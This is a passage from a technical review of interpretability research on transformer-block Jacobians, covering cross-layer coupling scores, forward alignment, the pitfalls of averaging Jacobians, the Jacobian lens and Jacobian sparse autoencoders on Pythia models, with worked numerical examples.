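In the ReLU example, the MLP has a Jacobian R with rows (2, 0) and (1, 1) at one input and a Jacobian R′ with rows (0, 0) and (1, 2) at another. For K = 1, the coupling uses only the top singular vectors of R′, which are (0.45, 0.89) for the input and (0, 1) for the output. R's response along these directions is 1.34, and its largest singular value is 2.29, so the coupling is 1 − (2.29 − 1.34)/2.29 = 0.59. Swapping the two matrices gives 0.34, so the score depends on which Jacobian supplies the singular vectors.

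For larger K, two Jacobians with flat spectra can get a high score without sharing any directions. Unrelated Jacobians in thousands of dimensions have nearly perpendicular singular vectors, so C is close to zero and the score is about 1 minus the ratio of S's Frobenius norm to the sum of its entries. That is 0 for K = 1, 0.68 for ten equal singular values, and 0.95 for 410. Dividing by the Frobenius norm of S instead would give unrelated Jacobians a score of about 0.

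### Coupling across layers and tokens

To compare layers, Aubry and colleagues take the last token of the prompt "What is the capital of France? The capital is" and plot C for every pair of blocks from 9 to 16. In trained models the plots show a clear diagonal with small entries around it, so these blocks share leading singular vectors. In models with random weights, the diagonal appears only when a block is compared with itself, where it follows from the definition of C.

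Same-token Jacobians at different tokens are also strongly coupled after training. The researchers also find coupling between cross-token Jacobians when they fix either the input or the output token and vary the other, but it is clear for only some pairs of tokens. Judging from the attention formula, this may be because a cross-token Jacobian sums the W_O W_V matrices of the heads that attend to the source token, and different heads can attend to different source tokens.

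The token plots show the absolute values of C's entries, which hides their signs. A negative entry on the diagonal would mean that R and R′ respond to the same input direction in opposite ways. The score penalises this, so the plots and the score can give different impressions of coupling.

Pythia 6.9B and 12B have public checkpoints from throughout training. In both models, the score for K = 10 starts low and rises until training ends at step 143,000. Coupling also becomes more local, with the strongest values between neighbouring blocks.

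How coupling changes with depth depends on the model family. On maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark, coupling in the Llama models starts low, rises in the middle layers, falls and then recovers slightly at the end. In the Gemma models it starts high and declines steadily. In the Phi models it is very low at the first layer, rises sharply right after it and then drifts down. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt had a small effect, raising coupling across the layers of the Llama models, lowering it in Phi-2 and hardly changing it overall in Gemma.

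Coupling concerns only directions, so the strength of the response can change even when the directions don't. In trained models, the largest singular values follow no consistent trend with depth, and the whole distribution of singular values differs considerably between models.

### Coupling and benchmark scores

For each model, Aubry and colleagues average the coupling of the last token's Jacobians over all pairs of layers and over prompts from six benchmarks. They compare this average with the model's score on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which combined the same six benchmarks. A linear fit across models has an R² of 0.8 and a p-value of about 10⁻⁹ when K is a tenth of d. The relationship also holds for other values of K, and coupling is more strongly related to benchmark scores than the number of parameters, the number of layers or d is.

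An R² of 0.8 and a p-value of 10⁻⁹ together imply about 25 data points. The p-value assumes these points are independent, but many of the models come from families that share an architecture, a training method and much of their data.

Size is also a weak rival for coupling to beat. These three models have the same number of blocks and the same d, so neither number can explain why their scores differ:

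| Model | Blocks | d | Training tokens | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 4,096 | 0.3 trillion | 39.30 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 4,096 | 2 trillion | 50.97 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 4,096 | 15 trillion | 62.35 |

More training data raises benchmark scores, and coupling also rises with training across the Pythia checkpoints. Longer training could therefore increase both without either affecting the other. Code Llama 7B would help to test this, because Meta made it by training Llama 2 7B further on code, yet its leaderboard score is 39.81, about 11 points lower than Llama 2 7B's. If coupling is related to performance on these benchmarks and doesn't just accumulate with training, it should also be lower in Code Llama.

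Another possible explanation is that the score's baseline differs between models. With K at a tenth of d, the score for unrelated Jacobians depends on how flat their spectra are, which varies between models. The average also includes each layer's comparison with itself, which always scores 1 and makes up one pair in 32 for a 32-block model but one in 16 for a 16-block model. We could remove both effects by leaving out the self-comparisons and subtracting the score that the same Jacobians get after one of them is given random singular vectors.

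Aubry and colleagues found the same link in three small vision transformers they trained on CIFAR-10, with an R² of 0.93 between coupling and test accuracy. The data points are checkpoints from the three training runs, and coupling and accuracy both rise during a run. Almost any other quantity that rises during training would also correlate with accuracy, so the high R² is weak evidence of a specific connection between coupling and accuracy.

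They also suggest that coupling explains why engineers can often merge, remove or reorder blocks without much damage. That is plausible, since blocks with similar Jacobians respond to changes in similar ways, but they did not test it by merging or removing blocks.

### Testing the linearised recurrence

Aubry and colleagues use coupling to explain two regularities in how a token's vector moves through the network. In trained models the path is straighter than in untrained ones, and in most of them the vector's length grows roughly exponentially with depth. Their argument describes each block as

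x → (I + R)x

They then assume that every block has the same singular vectors and values, and that the left and right singular vectors coincide, so R = USUᵀ. If x starts along a singular vector with singular value s, every block multiplies it by 1 + s, so x moves in a straight line and grows exponentially with depth.

The recurrence leaves out the constant term of the expansion, f(x), and applies I + R to x itself instead of to a change in x. Under Pre-Norm, which their equations use, attention's update Jacobian sends x to zero. The MLP's sends y = x + a to zero, where a is attention's output, so it sends x to −R_mlp a. The recurrence therefore predicts

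x → x − R_mlp a

while the block actually adds a and the MLP's output. If attention adds nothing, the predicted vector never changes. In the ReLU example with RMSNorm, the MLP's output at x = (1, −0.5) is (2.53, 0.63), so the sublayer produces (3.53, 0.13), about three times as long as x. The recurrence predicts (1, −0.5).

The assumption R = USUᵀ also conflicts with later measurements. A matrix of this form is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, so a block could never oppose a change in its input. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) computes update Jacobians of single blocks in Llama 3.1 8B and symmetrizes each one by averaging it with its transpose. A negative eigenvalue of the result means that the block opposes changes along the corresponding eigenvector. About 3,000 of the 4,096 eigenvalues were negative. Fernando and Guitchounts' figures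 for mean Jacobians of the same model imply a similar share in the middle blocks. Their update Jacobians also have low self-alignment, which contradicts the assumption that left and right singular vectors coincide.

Patrawala and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the updates of adjacent blocks on about 100,000 tokens. It averaged about −0.2 in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, so adjacent updates partly cancel in these families. If every block multiplied x by 1 + s, all the updates would point the same way, so this third prediction also fails. GPT-2 and Phi do not show the cancellation.

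The paths are not very straight either. Aubry and colleagues rescale each block's update to length 1, add the updates, and divide the number of blocks by the length of the sum. A straight path scores 1, and a path with mutually perpendicular updates scores the square root of the number of blocks, which is 5.7 for 32 blocks. The average score was 6.54 before training and 4.25 after. In a 32-block model, a score of 4.25 means that the 32 unit steps end 7.5 units from the start, compared with 5.7 if they were perpendicular and 32 if they formed a straight line.

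This shows that the recurrence cannot explain the growth of token vectors, but it does not rule out coupling. With the constant term restored, the same algebra describes how the gap between two nearby inputs changes as they pass through the blocks. That change depends heavily on how one block's output directions align with the next block's input directions.

### Coupling and forward alignment

Coupling measures whether two blocks read and write the same directions. Fernando and Guitchounts measure forward alignment, which is whether the next block reads the directions this one writes. They calculate the overlap between the 64 leading output directions of one block's mean Jacobian and the 64 leading input directions of the next block's. In Llama 3.1 8B, this overlap averages 0.016 for full Jacobians, about 5 per cent above chance, and 0.019 for update Jacobians. Only the final layer is much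 higher, at 0.068 for the full Jacobian.

Neighbouring blocks can be strongly coupled even when their forward alignment is low. Suppose every block reads a direction a and writes the same amount along a perpendicular direction b, so that R = baᵀ in each. The blocks are perfectly coupled, but their forward alignment is zero because no block reads b. A unit change along a adds one unit along b at each block, so after 32 blocks it has grown about 32-fold. If every block wrote along a instead, R would be aaᵀ, and the change would double at each block and grow more than four billion-fold. We therefore can't infer much about amplification through the network from coupling unless we also know the forward alignment.

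If neighbouring blocks were perfectly coupled, they would have the same input directions, so their forward alignment would equal the first block's self-alignment. In Llama, the self-alignment of the update Jacobians stays below about 0.20. The near-random forward alignment is compatible with perfect coupling where self-alignment is near chance. But where self-alignment approaches 0.20, a forward alignment of 0.02 would mean that neighbouring blocks share only some of their leading directions.

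In OLMo 3 7B, the forward alignment of update Jacobians is at chance before training and averages 0.060 afterwards, 3.8 times the chance level. It reaches 0.09 to 0.15 in blocks 6 to 14. Llama has no such peak, so Fernando and Guitchounts leave open whether the peak is a general effect of training or specific to OLMo.

The two studies are only loosely comparable. Aubry and colleagues computed Jacobians in context for individual prompts, whereas Fernando and Guitchounts isolated the last token and averaged over 1,000 passages before taking singular vectors. Calculating both measures from the same update Jacobians would show whether the studies conflict, and would require no extra derivatives.

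### Why an average can differ from its members

Averaging the two matrices from the ReLU example shows the problem on a small scale:

| Matrix | Rows | Largest singular value | Entropy measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| At (1, −0.5) | (2, 0), (1, 1) | 2.29 | 1.46 |
| At (−0.5, 1) | (0, 0), (1, 2) | 2.24 | 1.00 |
| Mean | (1, 0), (1, 1.5) | 1.91 | 1.52 |

The mean of the two Jacobians has a smaller spectral norm (largest singular value) and a higher effective rank than either one. The spectral norm of an average can never exceed the average of the spectral norms, but it can exceed the smallest of them. In a plain MLP without normalisation, the mean is the Jacobian with each neuron's slope replaced by its average slope. Neuron 1 is active at one of the two inputs and neuron 2 at the other, so both enter the mean at half strength, although neither input activates both.

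Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove a more extreme version in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*. In their setup, all the Jacobians have the same singular values and the same input and output directions, but the values are matched to the directions at random in each context. If the values are 8, 4, 2 and 1, each Jacobian has an entropy-based effective rank of about 2.1. As the number of contexts grows, every singular value of the mean Jacobian approaches 3.75, and its effective rank approaches 4.

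Averaging can also lower the effective rank. In another of their examples, each Jacobian stretches two directions equally, but the response along one of them changes sign at random between contexts. That response cancels in the mean, so the mean has rank 1 while every individual Jacobian has rank 2. A study of the mean would miss the second direction, however strong the response is in each context.

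They also measured the effect in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3 14B. They took 96 texts from 16 sources, including Wikipedia in six languages, computer code, poems, contracts and recipes, and cut each one to 57 tokens. They computed Jacobians at eight positions in each text, giving 768 matrices per model. When they plotted the 100 largest singular values of every matrix in two dimensions, the mean Jacobian did not fall among the individual ones. They made similar plots for the leading left and right singular vectors.

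These Jacobians run from a middle layer at one token to the last layer at the next token. Each spans half the network, so it has many more sources of variation than a single block's Jacobian. It also has no identity term, because a change to one token can affect the next only through attention. The measurements therefore apply to single blocks only by analogy. A block's same-token Jacobian contains the identity in every context, and averaging preserves it, so the mean of the full Jacobians can look typical even when the mean of the update Jacobians doesn't.

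Multiplying mean Jacobians can also misstate the blocks' combined effect. Suppose one block stretches a direction threefold on one text and leaves it unchanged on another, and the next block does the reverse. Together they stretch it threefold on both texts, but the product of their mean Jacobians stretches it fourfold. The effective ranks that Fernando and Guitchounts report for whole networks come from such products, so they may not describe the network's response to any particular text.

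### What survives averaging

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic also used mean Jacobians in the Jacobian lens, which they introduced in 2026. The lens averages the Jacobian from a middle layer to the last one over many prompts and token positions, then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix to link directions in the middle layer to words. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses it to express a direction in the residual stream as a short list of tokens. Interpreting the lens's output requires knowing which directions the average favours.

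To measure how much the Jacobian changes, Ostrow and colleagues split the mean Jacobian's response to a unit direction v into three factors. Each Jacobian in the average has a context (a text and a position in it) and a lag (the number of tokens between the input and the output).

- The magnitude is the average length of the individual responses to v, over all contexts and lags.
- The lag coherence measures agreement across lags. Average the responses within each context, take the lengths of these averages, and divide their mean by the magnitude.
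- The context coherence measures agreement across contexts. Divide the length of the overall average response by the mean length of the averages within each context.

Multiplying the factors cancels the denominators and leaves the length of the mean Jacobian's response to v. Both coherences lie between 0 and 1 and equal 1 when all the responses are the same. The product is largest when v is the mean Jacobian's leading right singular vector.

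The ReLU example has only one token, so lag coherence does not apply. The mean's leading input direction is (0.68, 0.74). The two matrices stretch it to lengths of 1.96 and 2.15, for a magnitude of 2.05, and the average response has a length of 1.91. The context coherence is 1.91/2.05 = 0.93, so little of the response cancels.

The factors don't show how much of the activations' variance a direction accounts for. Ostrow and colleagues prove that it can be almost all or almost none. They also give a condition under which the mean Jacobian is informative. If each Jacobian is the sum of a part that all contexts share and a part specific to its context, the mean's singular values stay close to those of the shared part as long as the specific parts rarely respond to the same change in similar ways. If the average overlap η between these responses is small, the error is at most √η times the shared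 part's largest singular value, or 10 per cent of that value when η is 0.01.

The researchers tested the factorisation on small transformers (two layers, d = 128) trained to predict sequences from a random process with three hidden variables. They could adjust how long each variable persisted, how fast it rotated and how much its meaning depended on the previous token. The lens mostly ranked the three variables in the predicted order, although the results for context dependence were noisier. One variable should have had a context coherence of zero, but its value was much higher in the trained transformers. The researchers take this as a possible sign that transformers are biased towards processing information in ways that don't depend on context. They did not measure the three factors in a real language model.

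The formulas for the MLP and attention indicate which parts of a single block's Jacobian should survive averaging over texts. On the value path, a head contributes the fixed matrix W_O W_V times a positive attention weight, so apart from normalisation the contributions from different texts add up. The key path reads the direction W_Kᵀqᵢ and writes toward vⱼ − v̄ᵢ, both of which change with the text, so its contributions can cancel. In a gated MLP, the s term has a gate value that is positive or only slightly negative, so it should mostly survive, while the t term takes the sign of u and can cancel. A frozen Jacobian keeps the value path and the s term, so averaging may push a block's Jacobian toward its frozen version. If so, a mean Jacobian would underestimate how much the block responds through its gates and attention weights. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have checked this.

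### Variation within single blocks

There is little direct evidence about how much a single block's Jacobian changes. Fernando and Guitchounts have the most data, with 1,000 Jacobians for each block. They report the median and the middle half of the condition numbers across texts. But they calculate eigenvalues, self-alignment and the Henrici departure only from the mean Jacobian, so it's unclear whether the individual Jacobians would give similar values.

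Fernando and Guitchounts could measure how much their Jacobians differ without computing any more of them. For any set of matrices, the average squared Frobenius norm equals the squared norm of the mean plus the average squared distance from the mean. In the ReLU example, the average squared norm is 5.5 and the squared norm of the mean is 4.25, so 77 per cent of the total is common to both matrices. For 1,000 unrelated update Jacobians, the squared norm of the mean would be only about 0.1 per cent of the total. For update Jacobians, the calculation needs only the mean Jacobian, its trace and the norms of the individual full Jacobians, all of which they already have.

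The result would still apply only to isolated tokens, whose attention factor barely varies between texts. The shared fraction would probably be lower for tokens in context.

Patrawala and colleagues found that blocks' Jacobians differ depending on whether a block's update opposes that of the preceding block. They compared 50 cases in which it did with 50 in which it didn't. For each case, they broke the preceding update into the eigenvectors of the next block's symmetrised update Jacobian and recorded the eigenvalues for the 50 directions that contributed most. In the opposing cases, the eigenvalues clustered near −1, where the block cancels a change completely, and near 0.5, where it adds half as much again. In the other cases, they clustered around 0, where the block barely responds. The comparison doesn't separate differences between blocks from differences between tokens in the same block,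 so it doesn't show how much one block's Jacobian varies.

Patrawala and colleagues' counts of opposing updates suggest that the token matters. In text that Llama 3.1 8B generated, newlines averaged 12.4 adjacent pairs of blocks with clearly opposing updates, compared with 7.6 for the word "sustainability". Numbers, dates and punctuation tended to have more than ordinary English words. In long Wikipedia texts, the count rose by about one for every 1,000 tokens of context. The researchers suggest that blocks revise each other more where a token's meaning depends on what came before it.

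The marker at the start of a text had no opposing pairs in Llama. It is the only token that never has others to attend to, and Fernando and Guitchounts put every token in that situation when they isolate a block. This is a reason to expect the Jacobians of isolated tokens to differ from those in context, although the marker is unusual in other ways and a count of opposing updates is not a Jacobian.

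## What does a block's Jacobian reveal about what the block does?

A block's Jacobian describes how its output responds to small changes in its input. Researchers usually also want it to show which concepts the block reads, what it computes from them and where it writes the result. The most developed attempt to get this information is the Jacobian sparse autoencoder (JSAE), which Farnik and colleagues built for the MLP sublayer.

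### Describing an MLP by its features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a long list. The directions are its features, and the list usually has many times more of them than x has entries. The autoencoder computes

s = TopK(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec s + b_dec

The first line, the encoder, gives every feature a score, and TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the others to zero. The second line, the decoder, multiplies each remaining score by its feature's direction and adds the results. Training makes x̂ close to x. Researchers use these networks because a feature often matches a recognisable concept, which a single neuron rarely does.

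Farnik and colleagues train two sparse autoencoders together, one on the vectors entering an MLP and one on the vectors leaving it. This defines a function from input features to output features: decode, run the MLP, encode. By the chain rule, its Jacobian is

J_s = E M D

where M is the Jacobian of the MLP itself, D has the directions of the k active input features as its columns, and E has the encoder rows of the k active output features. Entry (i, j) is the rate at which output feature i changes with input feature j. The training loss is the reconstruction error of both autoencoders plus a penalty on these entries:

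loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + (λ/k²) Σ |J_s(i,j)|

The sum of absolute values, known as an L1 penalty, favours a few large entries over many medium ones. For example, the pairs (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) have the same sum of squares, but their absolute values add up to 1 and 1.41. The penalty therefore pushes the autoencoders toward features for which each output depends on few inputs. Because the language model's weights stay fixed, the penalty changes only the directions in which we describe M, not M itself.

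For a single token, the singular value decomposition solves this problem. If the input directions are M's right singular vectors and the output directions are its left singular vectors, each output depends on exactly one input. But M and its singular vectors change from token to token. A JSAE has to find one set of directions that gives sparse connections on every token and also reconstructs the activations.

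With 32,000 features on each side, J_s would have about a billion entries per token, or a trillion for a batch of 1,000 tokens. TopK makes the calculation feasible by leaving only k by k entries to compute, or 1,024 for k = 32. An inactive output feature stays at zero under a small enough change to the input, so its row is zero. The function also applies TopK to its own input before decoding, so the column of every inactive input feature is zero too. Computing the remaining entries takes three matrix multiplications. On Pythia-70M, training a pair of JSAEs took 72 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for one standard autoencoder.

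### Results on the Pythia models

Farnik and colleagues trained JSAEs on 300 million tokens for MLPs in Pythia-70M, 160M and 410M, with k = 32. They measured sparsity by the share of the 1,024 Jacobian entries with an absolute value above a small threshold such as 0.01. JSAEs had far fewer such entries than standard autoencoders, though the paper plots the difference as curves and doesn't give a single ratio. Connection strength also varies widely between pairs of features. In layer 15 of Pythia-410M, the median pair has an average absolute entry of about 0.0007, while one of the strongest pairs reaches 0.40.

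At λ = 0.5 for Pythia-410M and λ = 1 for Pythia-70M, replacing the activations with their reconstructions hurt the model's predictions only slightly more than it did with standard autoencoders. Above λ = 1, every quality measure got worse, almost entirely because of the output autoencoder. Both kinds of autoencoder scored about the same on an automated test of whether a language model can explain what each feature responds to.

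The share of variance explained can be a misleading measure of quality. Delisle and Tan (2026, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*) found that a few extremely large activations can put up to 99.9 per cent of the variance along one direction. An autoencoder can then explain 99.96 per cent of the total variance and still miss 33 per cent of the variance outside that direction. If an MLP in Pythia has such a direction, a small drop in variance explained could hide a much larger loss in the others.

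Farnik and colleagues also trained JSAEs on transformers whose weights they had reset to random values. In the trained transformers, the Jacobians were much sparser and the JSAEs' advantage over standard autoencoders was larger. The researchers conclude that training produces sparse computation. The difference in sparsity matters because features from standard autoencoders score about equally well on interpretability tests in trained and random transformers, so those scores can't show that a method has found something learned.

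A commenter on *[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, the post that announced the work, pointed out a weakness in this comparison. If training only shrank the MLP's output tenfold, every entry of the Jacobian would also shrink tenfold, so fewer entries would exceed 0.01 even though the pattern of connections was the same. The paper checks for shrinkage, but only when comparing JSAEs with standard autoencoders on one trained model. With JSAEs, the norms that depend on all the entries fell while those that depend on the largest entries stayed about the same, as expected if the Jacobian had become sparser. Running the same check on trained and random models would answer the comment. The post's author agreed that more data comparing trained and random models would help, and suggested dividing the entries by a norm that depends mostly on the largest ones.

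### Extensions

The formula covers only GPT-2-style MLPs and starts after the normalisation. Extending it to the gated MLPs of Llama or Gemma requires only the gated version of M, which has terms in s and t. The connections may be less sparse in those models because a gated neuron's input direction changes from token to token.

*Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) offers a theoretical reason to penalise the Jacobian. Standard sparse autoencoders assume that activations are a linear combination of hidden variables, but sparse dependencies can make the variables of a nonlinear system identifiable. The paper reports that on GPT-2 Small, JSAEs with 12,288 features had fewer permanently inactive features than two standard TopK methods.

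*Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, an exploratory post on Pythia-70M, applies the idea to a whole network. It replaces the MLPs with transcoders, which are wide, sparse networks trained to imitate them, and freezes the attention weights and normalisation scales. This makes the strength of the connection between two features a fixed number, the product of the upstream feature's decoder direction and the downstream feature's encoder row. A trained mask permanently removes most of these connections, whereas a JSAE's connections vary with the token.

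Reconstruction improved as the mask allowed more connections, and many connections made sense, such as one from features for "university" and "faculty" to a feature for biographies. But most features died during training, and errors accumulated from layer to layer even when the mask deleted nothing. One feature for capitalised words after "of" kept 169 upstream connections, most of them to features for "of" in different contexts, where a single feature for "of" would have explained it better. The sparsity of the connections therefore depends on how finely the autoencoder divides concepts as well as on what the model computes.

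### How well the entries predict larger changes

A near-zero entry in J_s means that a small change in the input feature has almost no effect on the output feature, but a large change might still affect it. Farnik and colleagues tested this by varying one input feature at a time from zero to 5, or to 1 above its current value if that was higher. The median activation is 2.5, so the range usually extended well past the current value. The output feature was a linear function of the input feature in 88 per cent of 10,000 sampled pairs. In another 10 per cent, it stayed at zero up to a threshold, then jumped to a straight line. The remaining 2 per cent fitted neither description.

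They also subtracted 1 from an input feature and compared the change in the output feature with the Jacobian entry. The two nearly matched in 97.7 per cent of pairs in Pythia-410M. In Pythia-70M, 2.1 per cent of pairs had a near-zero entry but a large change. Typically, the input feature in these pairs was close to a threshold, and subtracting 1 pushed the output feature to zero.

A failure rate of 2.1 per cent per pair adds up in an intervention, because each input feature connects to 32 active output features. Subtracting 1 from an input feature would cause about 0.7 failures on average. The test also leaves out output features that were inactive before the change but would have become active.

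Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how removing one input feature changes a block's output features, using standard TopK autoencoders on the residual stream before and after the block. Across five public pairs of autoencoders for small Pythia models, the removal changed which output features were active in 74 to 89 per cent of cases. In those cases, the features that entered or left the active set accounted for 73 to 84 per cent of the squared size of the total change.

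The usual prediction multiplies the Jacobian entries by the change in the input feature and applies the result only to output features that were already active. Its median error was 0.739 on the main pair, where predicting no change gives an error of 1. When Li instead added the predicted change to the scores of all output features, active or not, and reapplied TopK, the error fell to 0.121. Most of the original error therefore came from the autoencoder's selection rule, and the block's Jacobian predicted the scores well even when a feature disappeared completely.

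These results apply to changes of one feature at one token, with the other tokens held constant. When Li removed several features at once from autoencoders trained for the study, the error of the improved prediction rose from 0.287 for two features to 0.458 for 16. Two real texts usually differ in many features, so the single-feature tests probably overstate how far the linear approximation holds. The autoencoders were also trained without a Jacobian penalty, so JSAEs might show fewer changes in selection.

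The connections also depend on the autoencoder's random starting point. Li trained autoencoders from six seeds and tried to express the features of one in terms of another's. Matching each feature with a single counterpart recovered 22 per cent of the squared size of the Jacobian in feature coordinates, and using combinations of several features recovered 57 per cent. A finding that one feature drives another may therefore reflect how one training run divided up the activations.

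### A neuron below its threshold

The other limits come from the block itself. In the earlier three-neuron ReLU MLP, neuron 2 has an input of −0.5 at x = (1, −0.5), so its slope is zero and it contributes nothing to the Jacobian. At x = (1, −0.01), neuron 2 is almost at its threshold, but the Jacobian is the same. The table shows how the second output changes as we raise the second entry of x.

| Start | Increase | Predicted change | True change |
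|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −0.5) | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| (1, −0.5) | 1 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| (1, −0.01) | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| (1, −0.01) | 1 | 1.00 | 1.99 |

The Jacobian doesn't show whether an inactive neuron is close to switching on. To find out, we would have to read the neuron's input, which the forward pass already computes.

With GELU, a neuron near its threshold has a slope of about 0.5, so it appears in the Jacobian. A neuron well below its threshold still barely appears. At an input of −3, GELU's slope is −0.012, so the Jacobian predicts that raising the input by 4 lowers the neuron's output by 0.05, but the output actually rises by 0.85.

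### A head that has already chosen its token

In a head with two source tokens, attention weights of 0.99 and 0.01, and values of 1 and 0, the value path of the Jacobian clearly shows what the head copies. The key and query paths, which depend on how the head chose token 1, are nearly zero because attention is close to one-hot. Both contain the factor a(1 − a), which is 0.25 for even weights but 0.0099 here, so the Jacobian shows the rule for choosing a token about 25 times more weakly.

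The rule still controls the output. The gap between the two scores is ln 99, or about 4.6. The table shows the effect of reducing this gap.

| Reduction in the score gap | True output | Jacobian's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 4.6 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 9.2 | 0.01 | 0.90 |

A different word in the text could easily change which token the head attends to, and the Jacobian shows almost no sign of this. To study how the head selects tokens, we would have to examine the query and key matrices directly, or replace a source token and recompute the attention weights.

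The softmax correction is a partial remedy that recomputes the attention weights exactly after the change and approximates everything else. When Li combined it with the second TopK step, the median error on the autoencoders trained for the study fell from 0.017 to 0.013, averaged over removing a feature and two milder changes. Saturated attention was therefore a minor source of error in that test, but the test changed only one token's features, not those of the other tokens it could attend to.

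### Different functions with the same Jacobian

Two blocks can have the same Jacobian at one input and do different things on other inputs. Suppose one head always copies from the first token and another copies from the most recent name. On a text whose only name is the first word, both heads put nearly all their attention on that word. If they share the matrices W_O and W_V, their Jacobians are nearly identical, so telling the heads apart requires a different text.

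Two MLPs that differ only in the bias added to their output have the same Jacobian at every input, even if one of them adds a large fixed vector to every token's representation. A full description of a block near an input therefore needs both the Jacobian and the output f(x).

Cirrincione (2026), in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*, proves that the contributions of separate attention heads can't be recovered from their summed output. In BERT-base, which has 12 heads of width 64, this leaves 11 × 64 = 704 undetermined numbers per token at each layer. The theorem is about outputs, but the same difficulty applies to the attention Jacobian because it is also a sum over heads. Researchers who have the weights can avoid this by computing each head's Jacobian before adding them up.

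### Does the residual stream justify linear reasoning?

*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues that the additive form of the residual stream doesn't justify linear methods, though people often cite it as a reason to use them. The stream at a given layer is the sum of all earlier contributions, each with a weight of 1. But a network without skip connections can also be written as a weighted sum, with a weight of 1 on the latest layer and 0 on all earlier layers. Since every layered network has this property, it can't explain why linear methods would suit transformers.

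The note rejects two narrower versions of the defence. The first is that each sublayer reads from the stream linearly, since an MLP begins by multiplying its input by a matrix. But an MLP can approximate very complicated functions despite this linear first step. The second is that each sublayer writes linearly, since its output is a combination of fixed output vectors. The note rejects this because a normalisation step after the MLP makes the output nonlinear even in the neurons' activations. That objection applies to Output-Norm and Peri-Norm, but not to Pre-Norm, where the MLP's contribution is exactly W_out times the activations. The note's broader conclusion still holds for Pre-Norm, because the activations depend nonlinearly on the stream.

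The skip connection does provide one guarantee. If we add v to a block's input, the output changes by

v + [update(x + v) − update(x)]

for a v of any size. The first term is exactly linear, but nothing in the architecture restricts the second. It could be −v, which would erase the change, and Patrawala and colleagues found blocks in Llama that nearly do this in some directions.

The note acknowledges that whether the second term is close to linear is an empirical question, and that adding vectors to the stream often steers a model successfully. It suggests that skip connections may make functions of this kind easier for a network to learn. It recommends judging such methods by their results instead of by the architecture.

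Some results do support linear reasoning over short distances. Jaca and colleagues found that displacements in the middle layers grew almost exactly in proportion to the initial change. Li predicted the effect of an intervention across two successive blocks of Pythia-70M by applying the derivative of both blocks in the residual stream, with an error of 0.053. When the prediction passed through the features of an autoencoder between the blocks, the error was 0.884 or higher, because the autoencoder dropped the part of the change that its features don't capture. This makes it risky to chain the feature-level Jacobians of successive layers, which is the obvious way to extend JSAEs to a whole network.

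### How far to trust singular vectors

Singular vectors are the usual alternative to learned features. They need no training, and the same matrix always gives the same singular values, though the vectors are less dependable.

The first difficulty arises when singular values are close together. If two are equal, rotating their input vectors and their output vectors by the same angle gives an equally valid decomposition. If they are nearly equal, a tiny change in the matrix can rotate the vectors by a large angle. Suppose a matrix has 1.01 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its leading direction lies along the first axis. Replacing the zeros with 0.01 turns that direction by 32 degrees. If the diagonal entries were 2 and 1, the same change would turn it by only 0.6 degrees. The rotation depends on the size of the change divided by the gap between the singular values.

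Individual singular vectors have no meaning of their own when their singular values are nearly equal. This affects the full Jacobian most, because the identity can leave thousands of singular values close to 1. A group of vectors is more stable than its members, provided that a clear gap separates the group's singular values from the rest. A study that keeps the 64 leading vectors should therefore report the gap between the 64th and 65th values. Fernando and Guitchounts compare groups of 64, which helps, but there may be no gap at the cutoff in blocks where the identity supplies some of the 64.

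The second difficulty is that singular vectors depend on the scale of the coordinates. If a matrix has rows (2, 0) and (1, 1), measuring the second coordinate in units a tenth as large changes the rows to (2, 0) and (10, 1). The largest singular value rises from 2.29 to 10.2, while the eigenvalues remain 2 and 1. The leading input direction, converted back to the old units, turns from 13 degrees above the horizontal axis to about half a degree.

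A transformer's coordinates aren't completely arbitrary, since RMSNorm measures length in them. But RMSNorm's learned gains then scale each coordinate differently before the sublayer, so a unit change in one coordinate can matter much more than in another. Feature-based Jacobians have a similar problem. According to the comment on *[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, stretching all activations along one output feature's direction would enlarge that feature's Jacobian entries without changing the computation.

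The third difficulty is that the Jacobian contains no information about which changes occur in real activations. Suppose an MLP stretches direction a tenfold and direction b twofold, but real activations vary by 0.01 along a and by 1 along b. The typical response is then 0.1 along a and 2 along b, although a is the leading singular vector. We can correct for this by multiplying the Jacobian by the square root of the activations' covariance matrix before decomposing it. This ranks directions by their effect on real inputs and removes the dependence on the scale of the input coordinates.

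The correction can fail if a few huge activations dominate the covariance. When 99.9 per cent of the variance lies along one direction, its standard deviation is about 32 times that of all the others combined, so the corrected decomposition would mostly show the response to that direction. Delisle and Tan handle the equivalent problem in autoencoders by removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of the 50 most important features that reappeared in a second training run from 4–39.5 per cent to 73–99.5 per cent. Removing the dominant direction before computing the covariance should also help with singular vectors.

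Even with these corrections, a singular vector need not match a concept. The decomposition gives at most d perpendicular directions. Sparse autoencoders are based on the assumption that models store more than d concepts, in directions that overlap. If so, a singular vector can mix several concepts that the block treats alike.

### Testing a claim about function

In one of the strongest pairs of features that Farnik and colleagues found in Pythia-410M, both features are active on tokens such as "didn" and "couldn", just before the "'t" of a contraction. The Jacobian entry between them reaches 0.40. Because the input feature already detects negative contractions, the entry is evidence only that the MLP passes this information on. Farnik and colleagues consider such pairs hard to interpret and leave the problem to future work. The example shows why it is important to check what the input feature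 already detects before using a Jacobian entry to describe what the MLP does.

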